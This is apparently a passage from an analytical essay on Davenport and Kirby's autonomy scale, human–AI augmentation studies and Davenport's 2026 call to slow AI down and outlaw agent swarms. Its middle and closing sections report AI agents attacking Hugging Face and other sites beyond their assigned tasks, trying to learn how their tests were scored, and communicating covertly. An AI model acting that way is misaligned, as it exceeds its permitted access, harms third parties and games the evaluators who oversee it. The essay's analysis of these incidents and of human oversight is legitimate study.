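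Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and makes no claim about subjective experience. The models' output often included details about how the injected thought felt, which he could not verify and which may have been made up. He also notes that the mechanism could be shallow and specialized, and that thoughts are never injected in ordinary use.

*Latent Introspection* (2026), a follow-up study, found an even weaker effect when researchers simply asked a model whether there had been an injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. If half the questions followed an injection, a "yes" would be correct 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 60 percent of the time, little better than chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that models can detect earlier injections, and warns that standard tests may miss what models represent about themselves.

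If Davenport and Kirby meant consciousness, nobody can say whether self-aware machines still exist only in fiction, and a manager could never have used consciousness to classify a product. If they meant functional self-awareness, machines have a little of it, but inconsistently. So far there is no sign that it makes machines more independent, though its place at the top of a scale of autonomy suggests that it should.

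### Aims that nobody assigned

Forming one's own objectives is easier to observe, since it shows in behavior. An unexpected action isn't enough evidence, however. If someone sent to fetch milk finds the shop closed and tries another, we wouldn't say she had formed a new objective. Better evidence would be an aim that a machine keeps pursuing when it no longer helps with the assigned task, or when it gets in the way.

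The most important case so far is from July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which were often unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how those tasks were scored.

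Nobody had assigned that aim, but it may have been only a means to an assigned one. A reader argued this in a comment on Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators. According to the reader, a system that tries very hard to complete a task will find it useful to communicate with others or influence the evaluator, so the behavior can be explained without "rogue agency". Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and learning about the scoring offered them another way to pass.

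Cotra describes behavior that fits less well with the idea that each agent cared only about its own assignment. Agents often helped one another even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Several volunteered to risk failing so that the group could learn something, and ended their own runs early as a result.

That still falls short of the independent objectives that Davenport and Kirby had in mind. The agents were all trying to pass tests, and training that rewards success may have taught them to value passing in general, even when others did it. In that case, the aim came from the training, though no one intended it. To test this explanation, a researcher could tell such agents at the start that they had all passed and see whether they carried on.

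For a company that uses agents, the effect of an aim may matter more than its origin. Suppose an insurer judges its underwriting system by how few new policies lead to a claim within a year, and the system learns to improve this figure by sending claims back for more paperwork until the year is over. The system is serving its assigned goal and has no purpose of its own, but a bakery whose kitchen burned down still has to wait for its claim to be processed.

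Davenport and Kirby treated self-awareness and independent objectives as a single step, but the agents' behavior is a reason to separate them. The investigators could establish that agents pursued an aim nobody had assigned them, without having to settle whether the agents were self-aware.

### How Davenport redefined the levels

Davenport soon dropped self-awareness from the scale. He and three marketing scholars reduced the four levels to two, task automation and context awareness, in *How artificial intelligence will change the future of marketing* (Davenport, Guha and colleagues, 2019). The paper appeared in the *Journal of the Academy of Marketing Science*, online in 2019 and in print in 2020. Davenport and his coauthors credited the contrast between the two levels to the 2016 article and added a separate dimension for whether the AI is inside a robot.

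Both names came from the old scale, but the meaning of "context awareness" had changed. In 2016, a route planner that accounted for traffic qualified as context-aware, and the level included working products such as Watson and neural networks. In the new article, the level requires a machine to "learn how to learn" and to go beyond what people programmed it to do. Davenport and colleagues compare the two levels to narrow AI, which works in one domain, and general AI, which can extend itself into new ones. Their examples of context awareness are fictional, such as Jarvis, the computer assistant in the *Iron Man* films.

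Existing products had to move to lower levels. Watson, which works on credit scores and tax returns, is now an example of task automation. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go, falls between levels. Davenport and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that intelligence is a continuum.

Davenport and Kirby call context awareness "distant" and cite Müller and Bostrom as evidence. They describe a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The survey dates from 2012 and 2013, and the overall median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, while 2050 was the median for the most cited authors and for the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom also asked about a machine that could do most human professions, not about context awareness, so the date applies only if the two are the same thing, and in 2016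 they plainly weren't.

The new definition solves one problem by replacing self-awareness, which managers could not test for and did not need, with breadth as the mark of a more intelligent machine. But it puts almost everything a company could buy in 2019 at or near the lower level, from a fixed set of rules to a system that learns from millions of customers. A manager choosing between those two would have learned more from the 2016 version.

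In 2021 Davenport, Guha and Dhruv Grewal changed the upper level again. Their *Harvard Business Review* article *How to Design an AI Marketing Strategy* has two levels, task automation and machine learning. Machine learning covers systems that train on large amounts of data to recognize images, sort customers into groups or predict how they will respond to an offer. Companies were already using such systems widely, so the top level once more described products that a marketing manager could buy. The 2021 version has no level for general intelligence or for machines that set their own objectives.

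## The advice to managers: augmentation, transparency and human control

Davenport and Kirby tell managers to introduce smart machines now instead of waiting for better ones, and to use them for augmentation. Machines at the first three levels could already do useful work, but none could set its own objectives or do many kinds of work well, so companies would still need people for the rest.

Even if people are better than machines at some things, a person and a machine together may not do better than the machine alone. People also have to know when to rely on the machine and when to overrule it. Davenport and Kirby assume that people know this but give no evidence for it.

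### What people were supposed to do better

Davenport and Kirby name two human advantages. People can interpret unstructured data, such as the meaning of a poem or whether a picture shows a good or bad neighborhood. They can also do many different things well. Davenport and Kirby expected the resulting judgment and flexibility to remain the basis of any company's ability to innovate and please customers.

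People have mostly lost the first advantage. A current language model can explain a poem's imagery and compare several readings of it, probably better than most managers could, though there is no agreed standard for judging this. The neighborhood example was already doubtful in 2016, because researchers at MIT had published Streetscore in 2014. This program learned from volunteers' ratings of photographs to predict how safe a street would look to people. Such a program learns people's prejudices along with their judgment. An insurer that used one to set premiums for bakeries might charge more in poor areas for reasons unrelated to the risk of fire.

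The idea that people have an advantage in breadth has held up better, if the emphasis is on doing things well. AI agents can attempt nearly any computer task, but they still fail most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. People keep an advantage in finishing a whole job to a professional standard.

### The seven attributes

Davenport and Kirby expected companies to assemble their smart machines from separate services, such as one for language and another for machine learning. They recommended a "cognitive architecture", a shared system that connects to the company's ordinary IT but remains distinct from it. Davenport and Kirby list seven attributes it should have:

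1. It handles varied data, because insights will come from combining text, numbers, images, speech and even genomes.
2. It learns. A manager who can choose between a system that learns and one that doesn't should take the first.
3. It is transparent. People want to know how a machine reached its decision, and won't trust it if they can't find out.
4. It allows a variety of human roles. An industrial robot runs by itself and a surgeon directs a surgical robot, but future systems will probably need several modes, including a way for a person to take control, as in a self-driving car.
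5. Users can modify it. Rule-based systems succeeded in insurance and banking partly because users could change the rules, while most other systems needed an expert.
6. It reports on its work in detail. Companies that bought digital advertising automatically said their customers insisted on this.
7. It meets the normal standards of good IT, with an easy interface, secure data and room for many users at once.

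The second attribute conflicts with the third and the fifth. A bakery with sprinklers and no claim in five years pays $1,000 under the invented insurer's fixed rule. Anyone can read the rule to find out why, and an underwriter who wants to charge more where the fire station has closed can add a line to it.

A learning system that prices insurance for bakeries adjusts numerical weights until its estimates fit past claims. If it considers 20 yes-or-no facts about each bakery and weighs each one separately, a person can read all 20 weights. But the effect of one fact may depend on another. Old ovens, for example, may be more dangerous in wooden buildings. Twenty facts form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, so a system that allows for every pair as well as each single fact needs 210 weights. A neural network can have millions, most with no plain meaning. An underwriter can't edit a weight to correct one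 bakery's price without affecting other bakeries. If the system updates itself every night, the version she inspected on Monday is no longer the one in use on Friday.

Davenport and Kirby prefer systems that learn, and they make no exception for decisions a company may have to explain to a customer or a court.

One compromise is to let a system learn during development and then freeze it before use. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) reports that JPMorgan Chase did roughly this with job applicants. Experienced recruiters spent a year working with an AI system to find traits that predicted good performance, and removed predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable, before the bank automated the assessment. A fixed model doesn't change while people examine it, but like any rule it goes out of date.

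Language models have changed this conflict because users can now easily modify an agent by rewriting its instructions in ordinary English, which largely achieves the fifth attribute. But a rules engine applies a new rule every time, while an agent may misread it or stop following it partway through a job, so it has become harder to confirm that a change worked.

People also turned out to be less suspicious of black boxes than Davenport and Kirby expected. In a March 2026 essay, *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation*, Davenport wrote that generative AI has helped hundreds of millions of people do their jobs. They use it even though nobody can fully trace how it produces an answer. A better argument for transparency is that people need to know when they shouldn't trust the machine.

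### Do people and machines do better together?

In his October 2016 lecture, Davenport called freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers, the classic example of augmentation. Teams of humans and computers beat both people and programs playing alone, because the human could choose among several recommended moves and knew each program's weaknesses. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

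*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of the idea on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 measurements of performance from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare accuracy on one task with quality on another, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

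Combinations of people and software beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A company that measured its staff before and after buying the software would see only the improvement, and might never discover that the software would have done better alone.

Combining people and AI did better than either alone, by 0.46, when the people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision.

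Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which people did several tasks under the same conditions. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. If people overruled the AI on 20 of 100 reviews, a combined score of 69 would mean that they corrected 8 of its mistakes and spoiled 12 of its correct answers (73 + 8 − 12 = 69). When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

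This supports Davenport and Kirby's advice for the work they had in mind, where people had better judgment than machines. It also implies that the advice gets worse as machines improve, at least when a person makes the final call on every decision.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI. Their October 26 results cover 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, and combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the measurements came with a test of the AI alone. In those, the combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

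AI alone clearly beat people at decision tasks and did about as well as they did at creating things, which is awkward for an argument that relies on human judgment. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 result, even though the two analyses share hardly any studies.

Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work. Those experiments may differ in other ways, so the division of work may not have caused the improvement. But the results suggest a different kind of augmentation from having an underwriter approve or reject each price.

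Another defense of augmentation is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't, which may be why the 2024 analysis found no significant overall effect from explanations. An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

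Many jobs provide little such feedback. An underwriter who handles 100 bakeries, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a claim, will see about two claims a year. She could work for a decade without learning whether her adjustments improve on the machine's prices.

A company may still want a person involved because the law requires it, or to stop a rare but ruinous mistake. These are good reasons that average scores don't capture, but they are different from the promise that people and machines will do better work together.

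### When augmentation leads to automation

Raisch and Krakowski object that augmentation and automation aren't separate strategies. Their essay examines *Only Humans Need Apply* and two other business books, and quotes Davenport and Kirby's slogan "don't automate, augment". Raisch and Krakowski agree that a manager looking at one task at one moment has to choose between the two, but they argue that over time and across tasks, each choice leads to the other.

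Their example is Symrise, a fragrance company. Its master perfumers worked for two years with an AI system that searched 1.7 million fragrances for links between ingredients and types of customer. They confirmed or rejected what it found until the model was good enough to generate ideas for new fragrances without them, so augmentation made automation possible. The perfumers then had new work to do with the system, entering each customer's requirements, choosing among its formulas, and refining the one they chose, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

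Automated tasks can also need people again later. JPMorgan's model learned from records of past employees, so it would perform poorly once bankers needed data-science skills that those employees never had.

Raisch and Krakowski warn that a company that only automates loses the experts who know how to change its processes, while a company that only augments pays for slow experiments that often fail, and keeps its staff's biases. They recommend doing both and leaving people responsible for the whole process because, they argue, responsibility requires intention, which only people have.

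Davenport and Kirby could answer that they care about jobs rather than tasks. By that standard, Symrise is a success for augmentation because it automated a task and kept its perfumers. Davenport and Kirby also never opposed all automation, since the second level of their scale is automation.

That answer is weaker when the same work needs fewer people. Davenport predicted in his 2016 lecture that "we'll need 8 lawyers instead of 10", and that such losses would come slowly. If software lets each lawyer do 25 percent more work, eight can do the work of ten. The other two are then out of work, although no machine has taken over a lawyer's whole job.

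Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan would drop the distinction between automation and augmentation. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, from October 2026, they write that it made sense when AI helped with individual tasks, but that agents can now carry out whole workflows. They want leaders to use the time saved to develop new products and markets. That would help the two lawyers if their firm found enough new clients.

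### Davenport's change of mind

Davenport revised his views during 2026 in pieces he wrote without Kirby. In March he judged that the book's case for augmentation had been correct "at least for a decade", because companies had used AI to help workers far more often than to eliminate their jobs. In an interview for Babson Thought & Action's *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, he explained why this might not last. Older AI mostly improved decisions, such as what price to charge, and replaced few jobs, but generative AI and agents produce content and perform tasks.

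Davenport also admitted that the book was wrong to suggest that some people could "step narrowly" by specializing in work too rare to be worth automating. His example in the 2016 lecture was insurance for dry cleaners. He now thinks almost any job has tasks that companies can automate without much difficulty or expense. An agent that can read any application doesn't need a separate development project for dry cleaners.

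When it comes to jobs, Davenport worries most about people starting their careers, because AI can do much of the work that companies usually give them. In his *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*, a technology executive at a large financial company describes staffing changing from a pyramid to a diamond, with few juniors and many mid-level experts. He asked her where the future experts would come from, and she didn't know.

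Suppose an insurer has 20 experienced underwriters and promotes two juniors each year to replace two who retire. Five years after it runs out of juniors, it will have only ten experienced underwriters. This also undermines augmentation, which depends on people who know enough to correct the machine.

One executive's account is weak evidence. Babson Thought & Action also reports Davenport's view that forecasts of job losses have so far been badly wrong. In his research, only 2 percent of companies announcing AI-related job cuts had the technology in place to replace the roles. Most based the cuts on what they expected AI to do.

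In February 2026 Davenport went further and called for slower AI development, after years of seeing no reason for serious concern. He set out possible methods that August in *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*. He expected little from the American federal government or global regulation, and more from individual states. Customers could spend less on AI or switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Software could help people build skills instead of losing them, and check whether countries were keeping to any agreement on what their models may do.

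He wants fewer new data centers, more testing, and a new model every few months instead of every day. He doesn't want a boycott. Some of his methods seem unlikely to achieve those goals. Switching to an open-weight model takes revenue from the leading companies, but it doesn't reduce AI use, and open-weight models are harder to withdraw if they prove dangerous.

### Outlawing swarms

On September 25, Davenport (2026) proposed in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments outlaw large swarms of AI agents. He still supports using agents in small groups, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or team can keep track of more. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. He also cites OpenAI agents' intrusions into the code-sharing site RubyGems, a German programming site and several Australian government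 websites.

The figures from the Hugging Face case support his point about oversight. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person spending one minute on each would need almost 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 719,400 among 1,200.

However, Davenport gives no calculation to support the number ten. At the same rate, ten agents would produce about 580 messages and files, which would still take nearly ten hours to read. The right limit depends on how much the agents do and how much harm they could cause before somebody notices.

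AI agents could instead monitor one another. Davenport discusses a Google DeepMind paper that relies on this, though its authors admit that nobody yet knows how to make it work. He thinks people must do the monitoring. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view, since its AI tools were overconfident and repeatedly left out evidence, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But the investigators had too much material to manage without those tools. A company can also restrict what its agents are able to do. For example, an agent without access to the bank account can't make a bad payment, even if nobody is monitoring it.

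A correct proof doesn't show that AI agents obtained it honestly, though close supervision can seem unnecessary when people can check the result. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and mathematicians can examine a proof without knowing what every agent did. Davenport acknowledges the achievement but points out that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had used private data from a researcher who was close to solving the problem himself. Davenport's case for a ban is strongest for work like this, where the agents' conduct matters as well as their results.

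A law would also have to define a swarm. If it covered only agents designed to work together, it would have missed the Hugging Face agents, which were supposed to work alone. If it were based only on the number of agents, it could stop an insurer from running 50 agents that process claims and never communicate. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile with Davenport and Bean's forecast that agents will soon handle most transactions in many large business processes.
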